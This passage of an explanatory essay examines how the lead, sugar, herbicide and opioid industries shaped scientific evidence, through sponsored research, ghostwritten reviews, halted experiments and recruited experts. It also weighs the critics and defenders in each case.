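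Both groups were exposed to man-made lead. The Dayton men worked in the same plant as the men who handled the compound, and the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes but dismissed it. If both groups in a comparison have taken in lead, the difference between them shows only the effect of the extra lead, and the comparison group's level looks natural. Lead in the laboratory's air, instruments and chemicals raised every reading further.

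Volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months, sometimes years, until they were excreting about as much as they took in. From this balance, Kehoe inferred that the body could cope with the exposure.

The measurements may well have been right, but intake and excretion can balance at any level of stored lead. Suppose, to simplify, that a body gets rid of 1% of its stored lead each day. Someone who absorbs 0.1 milligrams a day will level off at 10 milligrams, because 1% of 10 is 0.1. Someone who absorbs 1 milligram a day will also reach a balance, but at 100 milligrams.

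Kehoe held that lead causes harm only above a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He told the Senate in 1966 that he had never seen poisoning begin below that level in an adult or a child. By poisoning he meant symptoms that a skilled physician could detect. A child whom lead had made slightly slower at school had no such symptoms, so she could not count as evidence against the threshold. His observations were also mostly of men who worked in industry.

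From 1925, critics had to prove that lead was causing harm. This rule depended on the laboratory's monopoly on research. Proving harm to the public would have required long studies of people with low exposure, especially children, and the laboratory's sponsor had no reason to pay for them. The lack of proof then looked like evidence of safety.

### Clair Patterson's clean laboratory

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who was trying to work out the age of the Earth from meteorites. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so he needed to measure tiny amounts of lead very accurately. He kept finding far too much, because lead was also in the air, his chemicals and his hair. To keep it out, he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where the staff wore gowns and masks.

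Patterson then looked for samples from before industry or far from it. He measured lead in Greenland ice, in tuna from deep water and in mummies older than the Iron Age. In a 1965 article he concluded that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre and the level in cities at about 1 microgram, 2,000 times higher. People had been using "normal" to mean both "common" and "natural", so Patterson insisted on calling the modern level "typical" instead.

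Patterson's figures refuted the first part of Kehoe's argument but did not establish how much harm the extra lead did. He went beyond his measurements when he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", a phrase that Caltech still quotes. He reasoned that poisoning has degrees, and that the human body has had no time to adapt to a hundredfold increase in lead. Both points were plausible, but establishing the harm still required studies of children.

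Kehoe, one of the article's reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but advised the journal to publish the article so that others could expose its errors.

Patterson wrote in a 1992 letter to Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had offered him money for research that would yield favourable results, and that he had answered with a lecture on how future scientists would condemn their product. Soon afterwards, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute let his contracts lapse, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him dismissed. The timing suggests that Ethyl was involved but does not prove it. Patterson found other funders and kept his post.

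### The 1966 hearings and the question of sincerity

In June 1966 both men testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, had just told the subcommittee that low exposure might harm children and pregnant women. Kehoe disagreed. He said that no other air pollution problem had been studied as intensively or with such definite results. He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war, though Needleman points out that the early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites. A week later Patterson cited federal monitoring data that showed lead rising in the same city. He also attacked the Public Health Service for investigating lead jointly with the companies that sold it.

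Writers on the episode differ over whether Kehoe believed what he said. Nriagu thinks Kehoe knew in 1925 that his promise to withdraw the fuel was worthless, while Needleman describes him as boundlessly confident in his own data. Howard (2011), reviewing the book *The Polluters*, more charitably describes many of the scientists who helped polluters as well-meaning people who thought they knew best.

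The hearing gives some support to the kinder view of Kehoe. When Muskie asked whether he was certain that lead below the poisoning level did no harm, Kehoe said he was not and that he was speaking of probabilities. He added that he had more experience of the subject than anyone alive. Needleman quotes that boast but omits the admission of uncertainty. Kehoe also conceded that medical opinion had reached no consensus on the point. But he had known about the lead in the Mexican dishes for decades. Whether he was honest makes little difference to anyone relying on his results, because an honest man with contaminated comparison groups and no competitors would have misled them just as badly.

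Kehoe's monopoly outlasted his retirement. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, for an independent assessment of lead in the air. The organisers chose people they knew, made Kehoe a consultant, and left out Patterson and three other prominent scientists who were worried about lead. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the EPA decided not to rely on the resulting report because so many contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. The lead industry used the report in its publicity. Oreskes's "balancing of bias" was hard to achieve because industry had trained and paid most of the experts in the field.

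### Herbert Needleman and the children's teeth

Needleman, a physician who had treated poisoned children, supplied the evidence about low exposure. Blood tests mainly reveal recent exposure, but lead builds up in teeth over years, so his team collected milk teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren with no obvious signs of poisoning. They published the main results in 1979. After adjusting for social class and other differences, they found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance.

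Industry scientists correctly pointed out that a study like this cannot rule out every other difference between families. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry also accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and an EPA advisory panel rejected the charge. In 1991 he faced a misconduct inquiry through the National Institutes of Health. Kovarik, who plainly sympathises with Needleman, traces the idea for the inquiry to a law firm representing Ethyl and reports that the inquiry vindicated him. The accusers' ties to industry do not prove the accusations false, and the better reason to trust Needleman's finding is that researchers in other countries repeated it.

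### The end of leaded gasoline

The car makers' interests had meanwhile changed. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and after the Clean Air Act of 1970 it chose to clean up exhaust with catalytic converters, which leaded gasoline ruins. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976. It held that the law was precautionary and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before regulating, so the Kehoe rule no longer applied.

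The average gallon of gasoline held 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and from 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Average blood lead in American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, when the United States banned the last leaded fuel for road vehicles. Limits on lead paint contributed, but blood lead also fell in other countries as they gave up leaded gasoline.

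In 1972, health officials considered a child poisoned at 40 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. They lowered that level to 25 in 1985 and to 10 in the early 1990s. The average American toddler in 1976 had lead poisoning by the 10-microgram standard, at about a fifth of the level Kehoe had called the threshold. The Nation (2000) estimated that gasoline had exposed about 68 million young American children to toxic amounts of lead.

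Poorer countries kept using leaded gasoline for much longer. NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe* recounts how governments, companies and campaigners formed a partnership in 2002 to end its use worldwide, starting in sub-Saharan Africa. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

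## How sponsored reviews shaped opinion on sugar and glyphosate

Sponsoring a review article costs far less than supporting a laboratory for decades, as the makers of leaded gasoline did to remain the main source of data on their product. Few scientists write reviews on any one question, so each review can reach a large share of the doctors, officials and guideline committees who want an answer.

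Biased reviews are also hard to detect. A chemist can expose another chemist's invented measurement by repeating the experiment. But a reviewer can be strict with one set of studies and lenient with another without inventing anything, and readers would have to go back to the original studies to notice.

The American sugar industry and Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, were both involved in producing influential reviews of their own products. Outsiders learned the details years later from private letters and emails. People still disagree about how much this involvement changed, and in both cases those who doubt it changed much have good arguments.

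### Project 226

In the 1960s, researchers disagreed about which foods caused coronary heart disease. Most blamed saturated fat, which comes mainly from meat and dairy, while a smaller group blamed sucrose, or table sugar. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, commissioned a review of the evidence and called it Project 226.

Cristin Kearns, a dentist and researcher at UCSF, found the foundation's correspondence half a century later. Her team worked from more than 340 documents, according to UCSF (2016). Her co-authors included Stanton Glantz, who had received the leaked Brown & Williamson papers in 1994.

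*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reported that the Sugar Research Foundation paid Harvard nutritionists about $6,500 for the review, or nearly $50,000 in 2016 dollars. John Hickson, who ran the foundation's research, told them which claims about sugar he wanted them to address, sent them articles and read their drafts. The New England Journal of Medicine published the review, by Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, in 1967. They acknowledged other sponsors but not the foundation. The journal did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest until 1984.

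The reviewers concluded that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary changes needed to prevent heart disease were eating less cholesterol and replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

Kearns and her colleagues argue that the reviewers reached their conclusion by applying a double standard. The reviewers dismissed population studies linking sugar to heart disease because too many other differences between people could explain the link, but accepted the same kind of study when it implicated fat. They rejected an experiment on rats because people rarely eat such sugary, low-fat diets. They set aside a trial in which people ate less sugar and more vegetables because few would make the change. They gave few details and no numerical results for the studies of fat.

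The reviewers also treated blood cholesterol as the measure that mattered. Sugar looks worse if researchers measure triglycerides, another blood fat, so this choice alone favoured the sponsor. The choice was defensible in 1967, when scientists still disagreed about whether sugar raised triglycerides more than starch did.

*Distract, delay, disrupt* counts sugar and heart disease among its five cases of manufactured doubt. The label fits sugar less well than tobacco, because the evidence against sugar was far from settled in 1967. *In defense of sugar*, a study of the sugar industry's publicity in the 1970s, more precisely describes the review as exaggerating both the uncertainty about sugar and the certainty about fat.

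### The rat experiment that the industry stopped funding

The foundation's next project on sugar and heart disease cost over four times as much as the review and produced no published results. In *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) reconstructed the project's history from internal reports.

Earlier experiments had found that rats fed sugar had higher blood cholesterol than rats fed starch. An antibiotic raised cholesterol in the starch-fed rats but not in the sugar-fed ones, so gut bacteria seemed to be involved. Hickson wanted to know more, and in 1968 the foundation began paying W. F. R. Pover of the University of Birmingham, in England, for Project 259, a study of rats raised in sterile isolators so that they had no gut bacteria. The foundation spent $29,304 on the project, even though the Harvard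 reviewers had just declared animal experiments of little value for judging sugar's risk to the heart.

In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet. He planned to give the same rats ordinary bacteria and feed them sugar again. A rise in their triglycerides would have shown that bacteria turned sugar into fat in the blood, which would have supported the case that sugar was worse than starch. He needed about 12 more weeks of funding. In September, Hickson told industry executives that the value of the project was "nil", and the funding ended.

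An earlier part of the project had produced a different result. Compared with rats fed sugar, rats on a basic diet of cereal, soya, fish and yeast had more of a substance in their urine that blocks beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme researchers had already linked to bladder cancer. The foundation's own report called this one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats fed sugar and rats fed starch. The timing was awkward, since in October 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration took cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, off its list of safe ingredients because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours.

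Kearns and her co-authors conclude that the industry withheld evidence of harm, which is a strong claim to make about an unfinished experiment. Pover had not yet fed his germ-free rats the starch diet, so he was comparing sugar with pellets that differed from it in many other ways, and nobody had seen a tumour. The historians also say they do not know why Pover never published. They suggest that he may have failed to find another sponsor or that the results may not have been good enough.

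The letters show that the industry stopped paying shortly before the decisive test, when it knew that Pover had no other funder. When a sponsor stops a study early, there may be no results for anyone to find later, as there would be if it had suppressed a completed trial.

### Was there a "sugar conspiracy"?

After Project 226 became public, many journalists and diet writers blamed the sugar industry for half a century of advice to avoid fat. *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018), published in *Science*, disputed this using archives and interviews. "There was no 'smoking gun,'" they wrote, as quoted in CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) defended their work in a letter, *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, and Johns and Oppenheimer replied on the same pages.

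Johns and Oppenheimer point out that universities and companies routinely worked together in the mid-1960s, so the Harvard group did nothing unusual by taking the money. That is relevant to whether Hegsted or Stare deserves blame, but it is less reassuring about the literature as a whole, because a common practice could have affected many reviews.

Johns and Oppenheimer also argue that the Harvard group already believed what it wrote. The group had just finished a major study, partly paid for by the dairy industry, which found that saturated fat mattered most and that sugar had little effect. It published this result even though it was bad for dairy sales. The sugar industry approached the group afterwards. Hegsted was already well known for a formula predicting how dietary fat changes blood cholesterol, according to Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory*.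 Reviewers at the time were also expected to mix published findings with personal opinion. Johns and Oppenheimer say Kearns's team has no evidence that the review would have come out differently without the sugar money, and they seem to be right.

A sponsor that can choose the author does not have to change anyone's mind. Tobacco companies chose Clarence Cook Little for views he already held, and the sugar industry had good reason to choose Hegsted. Another expert might have been more critical of the case against fat or less critical of the case against sugar. The foundation paid people who already agreed with it, and Hickson made sure they covered sugar at length.

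The best argument against the conspiracy theory is that most heart researchers would have blamed saturated fat even without the Harvard review. The American Heart Association had already advised all Americans to eat less of it, and scientists close to the association and the National Institutes of Health had researched it extensively. The theory about sugar had "barely gotten off the ground". In the case of lead, by contrast, the industry's laboratory supplied most of the evidence.

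Kearns and her colleagues replied that Hegsted's record on dairy has no bearing on whether he treated sugar fairly, and that scientists in any decade should judge evidence by consistent standards. They also denied concluding that the review "meaningfully shaped" science and policy. Johns and Oppenheimer then quoted interviews with Kearns's group, including a remark that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". In the university's press release, Kearns had said that the review helped shape both public opinion and scientists' views. The published papers are more careful than the publicity. They make a good case that funding was hidden and scrutiny was uneven, but they do not show that the review changed what Americans were told to eat.

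The sugar industry kept sponsoring reviews. In 1975 the Sugar Association published *Sugar in the Diet of Man*, a set of supposedly independent reviews. *In defense of sugar* traces it to a council of advisers recruited by Amstar, then the largest sugar manufacturer, with Stare as a key member. Later reviews of sugary drinks also tend to reach different conclusions depending on who paid for them.

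### The review that Monsanto employees helped to write

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of its safety by Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht, and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at a Canadian consultancy. They concluded that, in its existing and expected uses, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". In the acknowledgements they thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" and named several who had given "scientific support".

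Some scientists already distrusted the journal, which also published many papers by authors with tobacco industry ties. In 2002 a group of them wrote a letter questioning its editorial independence and mentioning Monsanto in particular, TerraDaily reports. They had no internal documents to support their suspicions.

The documents came out in 2017, during lawsuits against Monsanto by people who believed that Roundup had given them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. In one email about a planned paper, which KQED attributes to the Monsanto executive William Heydens, he suggested "keeping the cost down by us doing the writing". Outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleague that they had handled Williams, Kroes and Munro this way. Another employee had hoped that the Williams, Kroes and Munro review would become "'the' reference" on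 Roundup's safety. A third asked whether the people who worked on it could have Roundup polo shirts as a thank-you.

The emails are good evidence that Monsanto staff drafted much of the review, but they do not show how much the three named authors contributed. Heydens was writing about 15 years later, and "so to speak" suggests he may not have meant his description literally. New York Medical College found "no evidence" in 2017 that Williams had broken its rule against ghostwriting, but its inquiry was brief. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's role "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgements disclosed it.

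Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for both companies, defended the review in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). He said he would expect a company to give authors written summaries of its studies, and that journals used to be much less specific about who counted as an author. He said people who know Williams laugh at the idea of anyone putting words in his mouth. Asked what would follow if Heydens's email were literally true, Borgert conceded that the Monsanto employees "probably should have been authors".

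Readers of the acknowledgements would have known that Monsanto helped, but probably not that its staff wrote parts of the text. This matters because a professor's name suggests that someone outside the company chose and judged the studies.

### Ghostwriting and quieter forms of control

Outright ghostwriting may be less common than the emails suggest. *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2023) examines three Monsanto reviews and a five-article journal supplement, and finds clear evidence of ghostwriting in only two cases. All the outside authors had done enough to deserve authorship. The reviews, but not the supplement, also met their journals' disclosure rules.

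Monsanto nevertheless had a good deal of control over all of them. The analysis distinguishes two other practices:

- **Ghost authorship.** The paper leaves out someone who contributed enough to count as an author, whether or not that person wrote any of it.
- **Ghost management.** A company plans the paper and influences its content, while the outside authors do real work and get most of the credit.

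Ghost management gives a company most of what it would want from ghostwriting, but it is harder to object to because the authors can truthfully say that they wrote and believe every word. Requiring authors to confirm that they wrote their own paper would not stop it. They would also have to say who proposed the paper, who selected the studies and who saw the drafts.

Other researchers drew harsher conclusions from the same files. Krimsky and Gillam (2018), in *Roundup litigation discovery documents*, found evidence that Monsanto had also interfered with journals and unduly influenced a federal agency. *The Monsanto Papers* (2018), based on 141 documents, reports that the company also sponsored ghostwritten articles in the general press.

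Nobody knows how many such papers exist. According to SeedDaily, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, thinks there are many but that they are very hard to find without a lawsuit. The known cases therefore come mostly from companies that have been sued, and they may not be typical.

### Twenty-five years of citations

In a 2025 study, Alexander Kaurov of Victoria University of Wellington and the historian Naomi Oreskes examined what happened to the review after 2000 and whether the emails made any difference. They summarise the study in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, published in Undark.

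The review is among the 0.1% most cited academic papers on glyphosate. Its citation counts range from 614 to about 1,300, presumably because databases cover different publications. Most authors who cited it did not mention its origins, including many who wrote after 2017.

Government bodies also cited the paper. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer, and explained that reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" were the most credible sources. That is a sensible rule for busy officials, and it makes reviews carrying well-known names very valuable to manufacturers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service continued to cite the paper without a warning after the emails became public.

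Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note that Monsanto had ghostwritten the review, but more senior editors removed it, arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published the paper and never retracted it. Farmers read Wikipedia, and AI models are trained on its text. One user from southern France complained that a man at a safety meeting had quoted the article to farmers as proof that glyphosate was less dangerous than table salt.

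These figures measure how visible the review was, but its effect on decisions is harder to judge. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said in 2017, in response to the emails, that its experts had been "under no illusion" about Monsanto's links to the authors. The review and one other disputed paper were two of about 700 references on toxicity in EFSA's assessment, according to a statement in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. New Zealand health officials were still using the review in 2024, but to support a claim that glyphosate has low acute toxicity rather than a claim about cancer.

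Regulators with the original studies on file have little need for a summary, but journalists, doctors and Wikipedia editors usually don't have those studies, because companies submit many of them to regulators without publishing them. Monsanto had given Williams and his co-authors some of its unpublished studies, so most readers couldn't check the review's account of them.

### The retraction

Nobody asked for a retraction in 2017, though Kaurov and Oreskes had assumed that somebody must have. They wrote to the journal on 25 July 2025, and Martin van den Berg, one of its two chief editors, investigated within a month. He told Retraction Watch that no complaint about the paper had reached him before, and that the journal could have acted eight years earlier (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). The retraction notice appeared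 online at the end of November 2025, and the news spread in December.

Van den Berg gave several reasons. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review, but the acknowledgements did not mention this. The company may also have paid the authors, according to the notice, as quoted by Nestle (2025). Their conclusion that glyphosate does not cause cancer rested "solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto", although other long-term studies existed. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not answer van den Berg's letter.

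The editor withdrew the paper under guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which allow a withdrawal without proof of fraud when an editor has lost confidence in a paper's integrity. He did not say that the authors had invented data or that glyphosate causes cancer.

In response, 66 researchers, organised by Borgert, called for the journal to restore the review. Their letter, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 after disputes with two publishers. Many of the signatories are senior toxicologists, and several edit or have edited journals, including a former chief editor of the journal that published the review.

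Opponents of the retraction argue that an editor should not retract a paper without finding a scientific error in it, and call doing so "censorship". They say critics could have published a rebuttal instead, and that retracting a paper 25 years after publication, when two of its authors are dead, leaves hardly anyone to defend it. These are serious objections, and the disagreement is partly about what a retraction means. Van den Berg had not shown that the paper's result was wrong, but he had a strong case if a retraction can also mean that readers cannot rely on the paper's account of who wrote it.

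The 66 researchers reasonably point out that the missing studies belonged to other companies, so Monsanto could not hand them over. The authors said so in the paper. That makes deliberate cherry-picking less likely, but it also means that they based a very firm conclusion about cancer on tests from one company, which sold the product.

Borgert and his co-signatories also object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity with links to campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study, and that neither of them is a toxicologist. Kaurov, who declares the grant, says they were studying ghostwriting and that this was "just a random paper". Their expertise would matter more if they had made a claim about cancer. Ten of the letter's 66 signatories declared recent work connected with glyphosate products or with legal or regulatory cases about them. Borgert paid more than $6,400 to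 make an earlier version of the letter free to read, and told Undark that he hoped Bayer or someone else would cover the fee.

Van den Berg has said that the journal will not reverse its decision and that anyone who questions his independence is "mud smearing and bullying".

### Two more papers under investigation

The 66 researchers argue that the review was right by citing later work that included the missing studies. One of their main examples is a 2015 review by Helmut Greim and colleagues, which covered 14 long-term rodent experiments and found no sign that glyphosate caused cancer. Another is a 2016 paper by four expert panels, again with Gary Williams as first author.

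The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating the Greim review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland on whether glyphosate damages genes (Retraction Watch, *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, June 2026). Kaurov, Oreskes and Jason MacLean, who has been an expert witness for people suing over Roundup, had asked the journal to retract both. MacLean says regulators used the Greim review to answer critics and reapprove glyphosate.

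The authors deny the charge. Kirkland says that his paper "was not ghostwritten" and that he and Kier stated in it that they alone were responsible for the text. Christian Strupp, one of Greim's co-authors, stands by their review. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and notes that a Monsanto employee, David Saltmiras, appeared openly as an author of the Greim review.

Heydens's email is weaker evidence against these papers than against the 2000 review. He named Greim, Kier and Kirkland as people who might put their names on a future paper, but did not say that Monsanto had written their earlier ones. The case against those earlier papers has to rely on other documents. The publisher has not announced a finding.

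Even if the authors wrote every word, the two later papers are not independent confirmation. Greim worked with a Monsanto employee and is one of the 66 signatories, so the letter cites one of its own authors in support. Three of Williams's other glyphosate papers were corrected in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. Like the judges in the table who had all read the same report, the reviews of 2000, 2013, 2015 and 2016 do not count as separate judgements.

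### What the retraction says about glyphosate

A manufacturer's role in writing a review is a reason to discount it, but does not show that its conclusion is false. Suppose an independent review is three times as likely to call a chemical safe when it is safe as when it is not. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the chemical is safe should move to 75% after reading a review that calls it safe. If the manufacturer turns out to have written it, the review would probably have called the chemical safe either way. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the reader should return to about 50%. Dropping to 25% would mean treating the review as evidence of danger.

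The secrecy might count slightly against the product, since a company with bad news has more reason to hide its role. But a company confident in its product would also want a professor's name on the paper, because the name makes the paper more convincing.

The rest of the evidence on glyphosate is extensive and disputed. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer or is safe at the doses people encounter. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered more than 6,000 studies in reaching its conclusion and said its new assessment would not use the retracted paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto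 Roundup safety study* (2025). A federal appeals court had already ordered the agency to reconsider its finding on cancer.

Scientists who commented in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* welcomed or accepted the retraction but disagreed about the chemical. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, said that one retraction does not affect the many other papers and official reviews. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, thinks glyphosate probably can cause cancer, but that the traces in food are too small to matter and farm workers face a significantly greater risk. He also points out that a 2016 review for New Zealand's environmental regulator cited the retracted paper and, like it, looked only for DNA damage, although a chemical can cause cancer in other ways.

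Shaw's example shows when the retraction should also change a reader's view of other sources. An official report that relied on the 2000 review for its view of cancer now deserves less weight, but a report whose authors examined the original studies themselves deserves about as much as before, provided those studies were sound.

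## How opioid makers built a professional consensus

Opioids are painkillers such as morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl. In the 1980s American doctors gave them to surgical patients and people with cancer, but were wary of using them for chronic conditions such as back pain or arthritis because they feared causing addiction. Twenty years later many doctors prescribed them for those conditions, often for years, with encouragement from pain specialists, state medical boards and the body that accredits hospitals. Opioid sales quadrupled between 2000 and 2010, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*.

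Doctors had come to accept that opioids work for long-term pain and that people who take them for pain rarely become addicted, though neither claim had good evidence behind it. Both claims came from a few small studies in medical journals, written by doctors who mostly meant well. Drug makers manufactured the consensus by paying to have the claims repeated until they sounded like common knowledge.

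### A five-sentence letter

In January 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine published a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who studied drug safety at Boston University. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one opioid. They found only four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given an opioid.

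The letter was reasonable evidence that hospital staff seldom saw a new addiction begin on the ward. Patients had received "at least one" opioid, which could mean a single injection after an operation. Porter and Jick did not report doses, lengths of treatment, or what happened to the patients after they went home.

The letter was almost useless to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe opioids for a bad back. Whether 10% or 0.1% of people who take opioids every day for a year become addicted, the records of people who took them for a few days would show hardly any cases. The likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is therefore close to 1.

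In 2017 Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and three other Canadian researchers published a study of how later authors had used the letter. They found 608 citations, and 72% of the citing authors used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. In 491 of the articles (81%), the authors did not mention that the patients were in hospital (The Washington Times, 2017). CBS News also misreported the letter when it covered the study, telling readers that nearly 40,000 patients had received the drugs, more than three times the real number.

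Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone pill. Marketing could explain the increase, but interest in treating pain was growing anyway, and citation counts cannot separate the two effects or show how many doctors changed their prescribing because of the letter. In a BMJ editorial, Becker thought the letter was unlikely to have changed care much by itself and treated it as a symbol of a wider failure of reasoning.

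The journal has since added a warning to the letter. Jick told NPR in 2017 that the letter's later history had caused him "a lot of angst" (WNYC, *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*).

### Other papers the companies used

The letter was one of several weak papers that opioid companies used in a similar way. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) picked five inaccurate claims that the companies had promoted and 15 articles that seemed to support them. They then searched for the articles in an archive of material released through lawsuits and found them in 3,666 documents. The table gives one example for each claim.

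| Claim | One of the articles cited for it | What the article offered |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids work for long-term pain not caused by cancer | Portenoy and Foley, 1986 | A report on 38 patients |
| Addiction is rare in patients with pain | Porter and Jick, 1980 | Hospital records, with no known follow-up |
| Apparent addiction may be "pseudoaddiction" | Weissman and Haddox, 1989 | A report on one patient |
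| No dose is too high | Portenoy and colleagues, 1990 | New hypotheses drawn from studies of opioid infusions |
| Screening can pick out patients who will become addicted | Webster and Webster, 2005 | A preliminary test of a questionnaire |

Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley, pain specialists in New York, published a paper in 1986 on 38 patients treated with opioids. It had no comparison group, so it could not show that opioids worked better than anything else. They had trouble managing only two of the patients, both of whom had abused drugs before. That result is compatible with a true rate of such problems anywhere from under 1% to about 18%, a range too wide to be reassuring.

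Companies used these papers differently with doctors and regulators. In 1998 Purdue gave its sales staff a template letter for answering doctors who were worried about addiction. The letter cited Porter and Jick and misstated how long their patients had taken the drugs. An application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for another oxycodone product listed several of the papers as references but never discussed them. In both cases, readers would have had to look up the originals to discover how little they contained.

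Gupta and colleagues chose claims and papers that they already considered misleading. Their count therefore shows how companies used weak studies, but not what proportion of the companies' citations were weak. They also did their search before the release of the documents from Purdue's bankruptcy settlement.

### Finding and training the right experts

The companies also needed doctors whom other doctors would believe. Drug makers call them *key opinion leaders*. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) describes how the companies recruited these doctors, based on 503 documents released through a lawsuit by the state of Oklahoma.

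In 2004 Janssen, which sold the fentanyl patch Duragesic, surveyed 1,000 doctors about who influenced their prescribing. The doctors gave 886 names, but only a few came up repeatedly. Cephalon, another opioid maker, wrote in a draft sales presentation that fewer than 100 such opinion leaders could influence hundreds of prescribers. Cephalon also sorted experts into "good eggs" and "bad eggs".

Janssen's categories were advocates, neutrals and opponents. In a 2002 email, Heather Thomson, who dealt with doctors for the company, wrote that advocates could present "well-balanced completely fair material", correct myths about opioids, and write or review guidelines "with an eye to suitable mention of Duragesic". Like the tobacco industry with Clarence Cook Little, Janssen mainly had to find people who already agreed with it.

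At a meeting in November 2001, Janssen asked its scientific advisers whether anyone should discuss Duragesic's potential for abuse. A note from the meeting records their answer as "'NO' – resounding and unanimous". They said such discussion would harm patients, prescribers and this class of drugs, and they may well have believed it.

These documents come mostly from one lawsuit, and Gac and colleagues based their account on the 15 they found most informative. The documents are good evidence of what the companies tried to do, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

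### How the claims became professional standards

In 1996 the American Academy of Pain Medicine and the American Pain Society approved a joint statement on opioids for chronic pain, published in 1997. They wrote that studies indicated a low risk of new addiction when doctors used opioids to relieve pain. They also warned that doctors who mislabelled patients as addicts were withholding drugs those patients needed.

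J. David Haddox, who chaired the committee behind the statement, was then a paid speaker for Purdue and later became an executive there. Portenoy was the committee's consultant, and drug companies had supported much of his research. The two men had held similar views before, but a family doctor reading a statement from two societies would have assumed it reflected the separate judgements of many specialists.

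Other bodies then built on the American statement. *Use of opioid analgesics for the treatment of chronic noncancer pain*, the Canadian Pain Society's statement by Jovey, Ennis and colleagues, was partly adapted from it, and Portenoy was among the reviewers. Doctors who saw pain specialists in both countries agree were therefore not seeing two fully independent judgments, because the statements shared some of their evidence and Portenoy was involved in both.

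The American Pain Society also campaigned for doctors to assess pain as zealously as they checked the four vital signs of temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. In 1999 the hospital system for US military veterans declared pain "the fifth vital sign". The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, soon required staff to assess pain consistently and record a score. Patients rated their own pain, since no instrument could measure it as a thermometer measures temperature. Recording the score gave staff a reason to lower it, and an opioid was often the quickest way.

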